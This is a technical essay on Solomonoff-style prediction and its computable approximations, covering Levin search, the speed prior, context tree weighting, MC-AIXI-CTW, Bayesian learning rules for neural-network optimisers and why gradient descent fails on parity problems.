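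Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough for such a predictor. Some programs of up to n bits get stuck, and nobody can tell which, but it is enough to build in the number that do not, h. To predict the next symbol, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then follows the first one that matches the data. Since h is less than 2 to the power n + 1, writing it down takes about n bits. Almost all of the predictor's complexity therefore comes from h, which gives information about which programs keep running but none about the patterns likely to appear in data.

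Some individual sequences also require a complex predictor. Suppose a master predictor always copies whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. If every symbol in a sequence differs from the master's prediction, the predictor being copied is wrong at every step. Each step therefore adds a mistake to a predictor that had the fewest, and since there are only finitely many short predictors, all of them keep making mistakes forever.

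Such sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols seen so far. It can learn any sequence that a computer could produce at a useful length, but after only 100 symbols, it needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next prediction.

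If we limit the predictor's time as well, the original problem returns. Reversing each prediction takes almost no extra work, so the sequence that a fast predictor gets wrong is also fast to compute. Legg's slow predictor learns that sequence but fails on another that takes even longer to compute.

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express claims about which sequences a program learns. For each such system there is a complexity level m such that, for any n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Suppose it could prove this for some very large n. A short program could then go through all the system's proofs in order, find the first one of this kind, and print the predictor it describes. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, and even n = 1,000,000 takes just a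 few dozen bits to write. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor whose complexity must be at least about n, which is impossible.

Legg estimates m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, but he does not prove this. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that his results limit the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. These conclusions go further than the theorem, which only rules out proofs that a predictor can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, however slow the sequence is to compute. The regret bound for mixtures, a weaker guarantee, can be proved in two lines.

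### The cost of trying every program

A computer with limited time can still try every program by dividing its time among them. In 1973, Levin described a way to do this, now called Levin search, for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits about 2^(−L) of the computing time. If some L-bit program would solve the problem in t steps, the search solves it in about 2^L × t steps, even if nobody knows which program that is.

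Ebtekar and colleagues describe dividing time in the same way for prediction. The resulting predictor competes with every short, fast program, but its slowdown grows exponentially with the program's length. The table gives the slowdown for several lengths, and the time that a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need to run one step of the program.

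| Program length | Slowdown | Time for one step of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 microsecond |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. For the 80,000-bit training program in the previous section, the slowdown factor 2^L has more than 24,000 digits. Theorists can still call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor, because 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem.

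In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which halves a program's weight if it takes twice as long to produce the data. The definition works in phases. In phase i, the computer runs each program of L bits, for L up to i, for 2^(i−L) steps and multiplies the programs' contributions by 2^(−i). All later phases together add at most 2^(−i) to the probability of a string, so stopping after phase i leaves an error no larger than that.

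The speed prior is therefore computable, unlike Solomonoff's prior, so Putnam's argument applies to it, although the sequence it fails to predict takes longer to compute than its predictions do. It still requires a very large amount of computation, because a 100-bit program does not run until phase 100, after about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Including long programs increases a predictor's need for data far less than its running time. A weight of 2^(−100) adds at most 100 bits to the mixture's total loss, whereas a time share of 2^(−100) multiplies the running time by 2¹⁰⁰. An ideal predictor can therefore include every program, but a real learner that tries them all cannot get beyond the very short ones.

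### Dependence on the chosen language

Even with unlimited time, someone has to choose the universal machine, which acts as the language for writing programs. Each universal machine gives a different prior, although *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) described Solomonoff's choice of prior as "unique".

The usual defence is that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol does shrink to zero as the sequence grows. But for a fixed string, we can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. Everyday ideas of simplicity do not settle which machine to use. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) asks whether x¹⁰⁰ + 1 is more complicated than ax¹⁷ + bx² + cx + d. The first has the higher degree, but the second has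 more terms and four unknown coefficients.

If a computable random source generates the data, Solomonoff predictors on any two machines converge to its probabilities, and so to each other. Defenders can therefore reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data. The philosopher Sven Neth noticed, and Sterkenburg agrees, that this reply conflicts with their answer to the charge of incomputability. That answer relies on computable approximations, and two such approximations need not converge to each other.

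Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for short programs explains the theory's success. Replacing the fair coin in Solomonoff's definition with one that lands heads 90% of the time would give programs of the same length very different weights, but the family of universal predictors would stay the same. All of these predictors have the regret bound because each gives every hypothesis positive weight, and Sterkenburg does not see what simplicity adds to that explanation.

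This is convincing for an endless sequence, where any positive weight is enough. For a finite amount of data, the bound is useful only if a good hypothesis has a large weight. The choice of machine then matters a great deal, and the theory provides no rule for choosing one.

### No free lunch

A learner cannot avoid the choice by having no preferences, since a Bayesian who gives all functions equal weight learns nothing from the data. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to every learning method. In the version Lattimore and Hutter prove, if all functions from inputs to two labels are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of exactly 1/2 on inputs it has not seen.

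Lattimore and Hutter also prove that there is a free lunch if the functions have Solomonoff's weights instead. When the set of inputs is large enough, an algorithm that is given the labels of all but a fixed number of them can achieve an expected error rate below 1/2. The proof relies mainly on one function, which labels every input 1 and keeps a fixed share of the weight however many inputs there are. They call the result "extremely weak" because it does not show how far below 1/2 the error falls.

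Ebtekar and colleagues examine why some guesses seem better than others, using the functions on the numbers 0 to 18 that the first section introduced. Given that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But consider the rule that takes the remainder of

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

after division by 19. It fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9.

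Class size alone is not enough to choose between the two guesses. Learning theory seems to favour the first, because a function from a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck, and this setting has only 361 linear functions, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the second function also belongs to a class of 361, the polynomials that begin x³ − 4x². Although that class looks contrived, we cannot rule it out by its size. Preferring low degrees is not a reliable rule either, because rounding down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe but does not resemble a low-degree polynomial.

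Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple functions does not by itself justify preferring them, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. There are 19¹⁹ functions on these numbers, about 2 × 10²⁴. If each function is given a number, a series of problems becomes a series of numbers to predict. If all such series are equally likely, a learner that has seen complete solutions to a million earlier problems still has no information about the next one.

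They make the same point with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function, and it survives a day if it gives the right answer for that day's number. Suppose the right answer is always the number itself, and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives a new number on the fourth day. More survive if functions that small circuits can compute were more common at the start. So selection can strengthen a useful bias, but it cannot create one in a population that has none.

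### Regret and the information in a rival's code

Ebtekar and colleagues build on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's idea that a learner needs to keep up only with methods it could have used, rather than trying to identify the objectively simplest hypotheses. For example, a learner doesn't need to match a predictor that already has next year's sports results, because nobody has access to those results yet. The length of the shortest instructions for obtaining something measures how accessible it is. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a 28-character command can download it, and the title is enough for somebody who knows the play.

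Formally, a learner has a universal machine and a store of information, q, that the machine's programs can read. For example, q might contain a copy of the internet. The predictor M^q is Solomonoff's predictor for this machine, so it gives extra weight to whatever short programs can compute with the help of q. If q contains a programming language that would take a long program to define from scratch, a program can use a short pointer to it instead.

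Let p be the code of a rival predictor and x the data. The information that p holds about x, beyond what is in q, is the number of bits by which the ideal predictor's loss would fall if p were also in its store:

I(p : x | q) = (loss of M^q on x) − (loss of M^(p,q) on x).

The theorem says that for every rival and every sequence, up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine,

(loss of M^q on x) − (loss of the rival on x) ≤ I(p : x | q).

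This holds because, if p is in the store, a fixed short program can run it, so the loss of M^(p,q) exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The loss of M^q therefore exceeds the rival's by at most the amount by which adding p would reduce it, plus a constant.

This improves on the older bound, which depended on the length of the rival's code. If the code includes a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows a regret of about a billion bits, while I(p : x | q) is small. A rival that contains 1,000 bits of the test answers can outperform by about 1,000 bits. In the example with 19 numbers, it is easy to write a predictor that settles on "every number goes to itself" after one observation. A predictor would have to contain equivalent information already to settle on the strange cubic before seeing all three observations.

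A second theorem limits how much information an engineer can add. If a short program generates the rival's code, even by making random choices, the code's expected information about x is at most the length of that program, up to a constant. An engineer who writes little new code therefore cannot expect to predict much better than M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues take this as their answer to no free lunch. M^q may predict badly in some worlds, but no accessible method will do much better in those worlds.

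### How far this answers Sterkenburg

The theorem answers part of Sterkenburg's objection that arguments for a particular universal machine look like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is a bias, but the learner gets it from its store of available information, and someone with a better language can add that language to the store. Two learners with different stores may still disagree about the same data, and each has a guarantee only against rivals whose code adds little to its own store.

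Storing past data in q also has a drawback. Suppose the data so far are a long run of 0s. If the predictor treats the run as the beginning of its sequence, the probability it gives a 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the run is stored in q and prediction starts afresh, that probability must always stay above a fixed minimum, because a rival sequence that starts with a 1 is now just as easy to describe.

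The theorem does not resolve the conflict between Putnam's two demands. M^q is incomputable, so nobody can use it. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a computable predictor can have unlimited regret against a rival that takes about the same time to run and makes the opposite predictions. An approximation to M^q therefore lacks the guarantee.

Li and Vitanyi argued in 1992 that many established methods are computable approximations to Solomonoff's method. One is minimum description length, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method is an approximation for some choice of machine and computing limits, so we learn little from calling a method one. In his view, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather ask which biases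 a method has and what kind of data they suit.

The guarantee also holds only for log loss. If the predictor must name the next symbol and loses a point for each mistake, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, and neither rule contains any significant information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that such a sequence doesn't seem natural, and they leave a bound for other loss functions to future work.

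The largest gap is that the theorem ignores running time. Suppose the store contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes, and the data are the digits of the smaller prime. A rival whose code contains that prime predicts perfectly. M^q has unlimited time, so it can predict almost as well using a short program that factors the number. The rival's code therefore contains almost no information in the theorem's sense. But no known method can factor such a number in a practical amount of time, so a real learner would lose about 1,000 bits to the rival.

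Searching also remains slow with a large store. The command that downloads *Hamlet* is 224 bits long at eight bits per character, so a search through all programs would reach it with a slowdown factor of about 10⁶⁷. Ebtekar and colleagues say their analysis does not cover the trade-off between computing time and data. The theorem therefore leaves open which predictor to run on a real computer and how to find a good one without trying them all.

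## Cases where the link is exact

Laplace's formula lets a computer score a whole class of hypotheses without going through them one by one, but those hypotheses differ only in a single number. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) shows how to do this for hypotheses that differ in structure and are far too many to list.

### Averaging over every tree

Each hypothesis predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the number of bits it needs can vary. In one of their examples, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the probability also depends on the bit before it, and is 0.5 after 00 and 0.3 after 10. Such a rule forms a tree. The root splits on the last bit, and each branch either ends in a leaf or splits again on the next bit back. Each leaf has its own probability that the next bit is 1.

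A tree that looks back at most D bits either stops at the root or splits into two branches, each of which can be any tree of depth up to D − 1. The number of such trees, N(D), therefore satisfies N(0) = 1 and N(D) = 1 + N(D − 1)², which gives 26 trees for D = 3, 677 for D = 4 and 458,330 for D = 5.

Willems and colleagues set the prior weights by describing each tree in bits. They write 1 for a split and 0 for a stop, and nothing at depth D, where the tree has to stop. A tree with a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The example above takes five bits at D = 3, so its weight is 1/32. This is like Solomonoff's prior, but with tree descriptions in place of programs.

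The probabilities at the leaves are also unknown. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have occurred at a leaf, the method estimates the probability that the next symbol there is 1 as (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This formula is closely related to Laplace's and comes from averaging over all possible probabilities, with extra weight near 0 and 1.

A context is a string of the most recent bits. The computer keeps a node for each context that has occurred, up to D bits long, and counts the zeros and ones that followed it. For a context s, let P(s) be the total probability that the leaf formula gives to those bits. The method then combines these values from the deepest nodes upwards:

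W(s) = P(s) if s is D bits long,

W(s) = ½ P(s) + ½ W(0s) W(1s) otherwise.

Here the contexts 0s and 1s extend s one bit further into the past. The first term covers the case where the tree stops at s, and the second covers the case where it splits further. W at the root is the probability that the mixture over all the trees gives to the whole sequence.

The result is exact because of the distributive law, by which (a + b)(c + d) expands into four products. W(0s) is a sum with one term for every tree on one branch, and W(1s) is the same kind of sum for the other. Their product has one term for every pair of trees, one from each branch. At D = 5, one multiplication at the root covers 677 × 677 trees, and one addition includes the tree that stops at the root. Each tree's prior weight is a product of factors of ½, one for each bit of its description.

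### One update by hand

If D = 2 and the data are 0101, the first two bits serve as the starting context. The nodes have therefore counted two bits, a 0 after 01 and a 1 after 10. The current context is again 01. To find the probability that the next bit is 0, the computer works out how the values would change if that bit were 0.

| Node | P before | P after | W before | W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
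| Last two bits are 01 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Last bit is 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Root | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The nodes on the other branch keep their old values, so W for "last bit is 0" stays at 1/2. The new value at the root is therefore ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 3/8 × 1/2 = 1/8. Dividing by the old value, 3/16, gives the next 0 a probability of 2/3.

With only five trees, we can check this by going through them all. The tree that never splits has a prior weight of 1/2 and gave the two counted bits a probability of 1/8. The other four each have a prior weight of 1/8 and gave those bits a probability of 1/4. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight is 1/3 for the tree that never splits and 2/3 for the other four combined. The tree that never splits gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the others each give it 3/4, so the weighted average is 2/3.

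Each new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on the path from the root to the current context. At D = 5, updating six nodes accounts for all 458,330 trees. At D = 96, it takes 97 nodes, and the number of trees has about 10²⁸ digits. Memory also stays manageable, since there are at most n(D + 1) nodes after n bits.

### What the average can and cannot learn

The regret bound for mixtures applies, with an extra term because the method has to learn the leaf probabilities. For any sequence of n bits, with n at least k, the regret against a tree with k leaves and any leaf probabilities is at most the length of the tree's description plus ½ log₂(n/k) + 1 bits for each leaf. For the three-leaf example and a million bits, the bound is about 35.5 bits.

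The regret may be much smaller in practice. Willems and colleagues work through the seven bits 0110100, preceded by 010, with D = 3. The mixture's loss is 8.43 bits, compared with 7.39 for the three-leaf rule with its probabilities already filled in.

They were designing a data compressor, and earlier compressors of this type had tried to identify the right tree before predicting. Those methods needed constants that didn't matter in the long run but could matter a great deal for a file of realistic length. Averaging removed the constants but still required choosing the limit D, which a later version removed.

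Researchers have kept extending the method. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) changed the weighting to cover a larger class with a similar amount of computation, and consistently improved compression on a standard collection of files. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the average remains exact for any finite alphabet, and *Context-tree weighting for real-valued time series* (2021) applies the same "stop or split" calculation to measurements. The method is still in use, and *bacontrees* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, reproduces the original probabilities exactly.

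Context tree weighting easily learns the pattern 0010 repeated, which Laplace's formula failed to learn in the previous section. In that pattern a 1 follows three 0s and a 0 follows everything else, so D = 3 is enough. Like any computable method, context tree weighting still fails on the sequence that Putnam's construction produces for it.

It also learns some simple sources very slowly. Suppose that nine times out of ten, the next bit is 1 if the last 20 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they contain an even number. A short program can describe this source, but a tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,048,576 possible contexts, and each leaf starts from a probability of 1/2. The calculation takes little computation because the leaves are independent, but that independence also means nothing learned in one context helps in another.

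### An agent built on context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues used context trees to build a working agent modelled on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI averages over all programs and searches through all possible futures, which no computer can do. MC-AIXI-CTW instead averages over trees, with one set of trees for each bit of what it observes, including its reward. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the agent's predictions and samples promising actions more often.

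The agent started without the rules of any game and had to learn what its actions did from the strings of bits it received. The table shows what it needed to play eight small games at or near the best possible level on a workstation of the time.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
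| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two other learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison. Planning several steps ahead made little or no difference in most of the games, and Veness and colleagues suspected that these depended more on learning an accurate model. Planning did help in the extended tiger game, where the agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent averaged 3.97 points per step with full planning, compared with −0.97 with a simpler search that built no tree of future actions.

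The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and the smell of food. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view.

Limited computation meant the agent could plan only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the game, with 4 in Pacman. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because its calculation already includes the future value of information. With such a short horizon, the agent's calculation missed much of that value, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions, very often at first and less often over time.

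The theoretical guarantees are also narrower than AIXI's. They cover environments with fixed rules in which the next observation depends on a limited amount of recent history. To show that the agent's long-run reward approaches the optimum, Veness and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. They acknowledge that their argument is not completely rigorous.

The agent built by Veness and colleagues exactly calculates a Bayesian mixture over a much smaller class than Solomonoff's. They call their method a direct approximation of AIXI, and the formulas for choosing actions look almost the same. But there is no bound on how much worse the agent's predictions are than Solomonoff's, and with deeper trees it would still not be averaging over programs.

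### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

A neural network's parameters all interact, so there is no known shortcut for summing over all their possible settings. The other approach starts by rewriting Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem, which a computer can solve approximately.

Let q be any way of dividing belief among the hypotheses, with shares qᵢ that sum to 1. Score it by its expected log loss on the data x plus its KL divergence from the prior:

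J(q) = the sum over i of qᵢ [−log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(qᵢ/wᵢ)].

The first part is small if q favours hypotheses that fit the data, and the second is small if q stays close to the prior. Combining the logarithms gives

J(q) = the sum over i of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / (wᵢνᵢ(x))).

Since the posterior weight pᵢ is wᵢνᵢ(x)/ξ(x), we can replace wᵢνᵢ(x) with pᵢξ(x):

J(q) = KL(q‖p) − log₂ ξ(x).

The last term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The posterior is therefore the unique minimiser of J, and the minimum value is the mixture's log loss.

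In the example from the first section, the hypotheses that remain after 0101 are "alternate", with a prior weight of 1/8 and no loss, and "fair coin", with a prior weight of 1/4 and a loss of four bits. Putting all belief in "alternate" gives J = 3 bits, and dividing it equally gives 3.5 bits. The posterior weights of 8/9 and 1/9 give 2.83 bits, which is exactly the mixture's loss. The regret bound also follows, because putting all belief in hypothesis i gives J = −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ), and the minimum of J cannot be higher than that.

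### From Gaussians to gradient descent

Bayes' rule is no easier to compute in this form, because q can still be any distribution over the hypotheses. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) restricts q to a simple family and improves it step by step. For a neural network, this is usually the family of Gaussian distributions over the parameters, each with a centre m and a spread. The best Gaussian is the one closest to the posterior, measured by KL(q‖p).

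Let L(θ) be the network's total loss on the data plus a penalty that represents the prior, with all logarithms now natural. The quantity to minimise is then the average of L over the cloud minus the cloud's entropy, which is larger for wider clouds. Khan and Rue minimise it with natural gradients. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the numbers that describe the cloud can move, but moving the centre by one unit changes a narrow cloud far more than a wide one. A natural gradient step therefore limits the KL divergence between the old cloud and the new one.

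Suppose first that the spread is fixed, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The entropy is then constant and drops out, leaving the update

new m = old m − ρ × (average gradient of L over the cloud),

where ρ is the learning rate. This is almost gradient descent. The remaining step, called the delta method, replaces the average over the cloud with the gradient at its centre. The random batches in SGD are a further approximation.

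Newton's method comes from letting the spread vary as well. Let S be the precision matrix, which is large in directions where the cloud is narrow. The rule becomes

new S = (1 − ρ) × old S + ρ × (average curvature of L),

new m = old m − ρ × (new S)⁻¹ × (average gradient of L).

Applying the delta method to both averages and setting ρ to 1 gives Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature of the loss. Adam, the most common refinement of SGD, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. Deriving methods like Adam from the Bayesian rule takes several more approximations.

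| Algorithm | Candidates for q | Further approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gaussians with fixed spread | Delta method |
| SGD | Gaussians with fixed spread | Delta method; random batches |
| Newton's method | All Gaussians | Delta method; learning rate of 1 |
| RMSprop and Adam | Gaussians with a separate spread for each parameter | Delta method; random batches; approximate curvature; a square root in the scaling; a scale that changes slowly |

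The delta method can change which solution is chosen, because it uses only the loss at the centre of the cloud. Suppose the loss has two valleys, one with a minimum of 1 and a curvature of 10, the other with a minimum of 2 and a curvature of 0.2. Over a cloud with variance 1 centred on the minimum, the average loss is the minimum plus half the curvature, or 6 in the first valley and 2.1 in the second. Minimising the Bayesian objective therefore selects the wide valley, while minimising the loss at the centre selects the narrow one.

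We cannot justify this step by shrinking the distribution to a point, because its entropy would fall to minus infinity and the objective would become meaningless. Khan and Rue therefore call non-Bayesian solutions "crude approximations" of Bayesian ones.

The rule needs no approximation in some cases, such as linear regression with a squared penalty on the parameters. The loss there is quadratic, so the posterior is a Gaussian, and a single step with ρ = 1 reaches it exactly from any starting point.

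The derivation is less informative for neural networks. Once the spread is fixed and the average is dropped, the only Bayesian part left is the penalty for the prior. The same derivation applies to any smooth loss, including those on which gradient descent fails. Deriving Adam also requires five approximations that its inventors did not take from the theory. Khan and Rue say they do not claim that these algorithms work well because the rule produces them.

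### Variational training on large networks

Khan and Rue expect averaging over the cloud to work better than using its centre alone, and this prediction can be tested. Undoing the delta method produces new algorithms, known as variational training. *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* (2020) explains that such an algorithm differs from Newton's method because it measures gradients and curvature at settings drawn at random from the cloud. The trained network then has a spread for every parameter, which indicates how uncertain its predictions are.

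One such algorithm, IVON, is now efficient enough to train fairly large networks. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) compares it with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, on networks that answer questions about images. Training with IVON took 0.8% to 4.2% longer, and used slightly more memory for one network and moderately more for a larger one.

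Language models are a harder test, but in 2024 Shen and colleagues reported that IVON matched or outperformed Adam when training GPT-2, an early large language model, from scratch. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) uses the same set-up to train a 125-million-parameter version on about 50 billion tokens, once with IVON and once with AdamW. The IVON run weighted the data as 10 billion observations, about a fifth of the number of tokens, whereas Bayes' rule would count every token once. So even IVON, the algorithm that stays closest to the theory, uses a setting that the theory does not supply.

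AdamW is no longer the best standard of comparison either, because other optimisers have outperformed it. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports tests on a GPT-2 model with 1.56 billion parameters, trained on 31 billion tokens. AdamW reached a loss of 2.64 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). SOAP and FOAM, two optimisers that also account for how parameters interact, reached losses 0.04 nats lower, while repeated AdamW runs differed by only about 0.0002 nats. In a small image-classification test with one run per method, AdamW classified 58.6% of images correctly and SOAP 67.1%.

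The IVON results show that averaging over a cloud is practical, and they give some support to the prediction that it helps. They do not show that the cloud is close to the true posterior. Calculating the gap, KL(q‖p), would require ξ(x), and variational training is designed to avoid computing that sum over all hypotheses.

### A full comparison or a rich class

Context tree weighting compares every hypothesis in a narrow class. Variational training allows every function that the neural network can represent, but it finds its Gaussian by local search. For a large network, the objective can have many local minima, and the search improves a single Gaussian from its starting point.

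Using several Gaussians at once helps only a little. Khan and Rue derive a rule for a mixture of Gaussians, in which the entropy term tends to push them into different valleys of the loss. Someone still has to choose their number and starting positions, and two of them may end up in the same valley. A mixture of ten Gaussians can cover at most ten valleys, and nobody knows how many a large network has.

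Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a difficulty with priors for agents, and the two methods fall on either side of it. Learning is provably efficient for some priors, such as those over environments with few states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. But these priors usually don't include any version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, and they are too limited to describe the real world. They also assume that no mistake is irreversible, as Veness and colleagues had to assume for MC-AIXI-CTW. Without that assumption, even approximating the best strategy for a small number of hypotheses with no randomness is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

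Context trees are a partial exception to Kosoy's point about Occam's razor, because larger trees get less weight. But tree size is a poor measure of simplicity for sources like the one with 20 bits, which has a short program but needs a tree with a million leaves. A richer language would describe that source briefly, but its hypotheses would no longer split into independent parts, and the shortcut for summing over trees quickly depends on that independence.

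## What is lost when a model is found by local search

Without a shortcut for summing over hypotheses, engineers improve one model at a time. The regret bound for mixtures does not apply to the resulting model.

### Where the guarantee uses every hypothesis

The bound holds because every hypothesis keeps some weight in the mixture. Even a hypothesis whose posterior weight has fallen to a billionth can recover if the others later predict worse than it does, so nobody has to guess the best one in advance.

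Suppose instead that someone saves every model in an SGD run, a million of them, and uses an equally weighted mixture of these to predict a fresh sequence. For any saved model v and any hypothesis i that the run never visited,

regret against i ≤ log₂(1/wᵥ) + (loss of v − loss of i).

The first term is only about 20 bits, but the second can grow without limit. If the best saved model's loss is 0.1 bits per symbol higher than that of hypothesis i, the difference is 100,000 bits after a million symbols, and reweighting the saved models cannot remove it.

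In practice, engineers keep only the last model, and relying on a single hypothesis can lead to more errors even if the search for it is perfect. The AI researcher Michael Cohen explained this in the discussion of his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w for the full mixture, but with 1/w for a predictor that always follows the most probable hypothesis.

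For example, take 1,024 hypotheses with almost equal weights, of which the true one has slightly the least. Each false hypothesis makes one mistake, the one with the most weight at step 1, the next at step 2 and so on. A predictor that always follows the remaining hypothesis with the most weight makes 1,023 errors in a row, because it drops each hypothesis only after that hypothesis has made its mistake. The mixture's total log loss is only about 10 bits, because at most steps the hypotheses that predict correctly hold nearly all the weight.

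Cohen called this situation "pretty preposterous" for real data. He expected even a paragraph of text to rule out at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth. As long as observations keep eliminating hypotheses at that rate, the single-hypothesis predictor also makes only a logarithmic number of errors.

The outcome of a local search also depends on its path. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a series of probabilities. If the hypotheses treat switches as independent, the order of the switches doesn't affect the product, but it does affect SGD's answer. In the switching example, if SGD starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1, it puts the probability of another switch at 0.47 after a switch followed by a repeat, and at 0.53 after a repeat followed by a switch. Laplace's formula gives 1/2 in both cases. With one parameter, such differences stay small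 if the steps are small, but in a network whose loss has many valleys, an early difference can determine which valley the search enters.

### Learning a parity rule

The proof doesn't guarantee that local search will find a good hypothesis, but that doesn't mean it will miss one. But on parity problems, local search almost always misses the right hypothesis, although other methods find it easily.

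Each input is a string of bits. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each position is either in the rule or not, so for 30-bit inputs there are 2³⁰ possible rules, about 1.07 billion.

Any two different rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A random example therefore has an even chance of eliminating a given wrong rule, and the rule survives 40 examples with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. On average, about 0.001 wrong rules are left, so a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all the rules has almost certainly identified the right one. The total log loss is at most 30 bits, because each label either follows from the earlier examples or is a fair coin toss that halves the number of remaining rules.

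A computer can do this without going through a billion rules one by one. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i is in the rule and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation for whether a sum is odd (1) or even (0). With three bits, the input 110 with label 1 gives v₁ + v₂ = 1, the input 011 with label 1 gives v₂ + v₃ = 1, and the input 111 with label 0 gives v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Adding the first and third equations gives v₃ = 1, because v₁ and v₂ each appear twice and cancel. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. This procedure, Gaussian elimination, takes tens of thousands of elementary operations for 30 bits. Like context tree weighting, it uses a shortcut to get the result of an exhaustive comparison.

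Local search has no signal to follow here, because a partly correct candidate is no more accurate than one that is entirely wrong. Suppose the rule uses 15 positions and a candidate has 14 of them right. It still labels exactly half of the inputs correctly, the same as a candidate with none of them right.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer on random parity rules. The layer had ten units for each input bit, more than enough to represent every such rule. The network's accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs grew longer. At around 30 bits, it was still no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

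### Why the gradient hardly depends on the rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is true. The calculation is simplest for squared error, with labels written as +1 and −1. Let h(x) be the true label, p(x) the network's output, and gⱼ(x) the slope of that output in parameter j. The slope of the average loss in parameter j is

average of (p(x) − h(x)) gⱼ(x).

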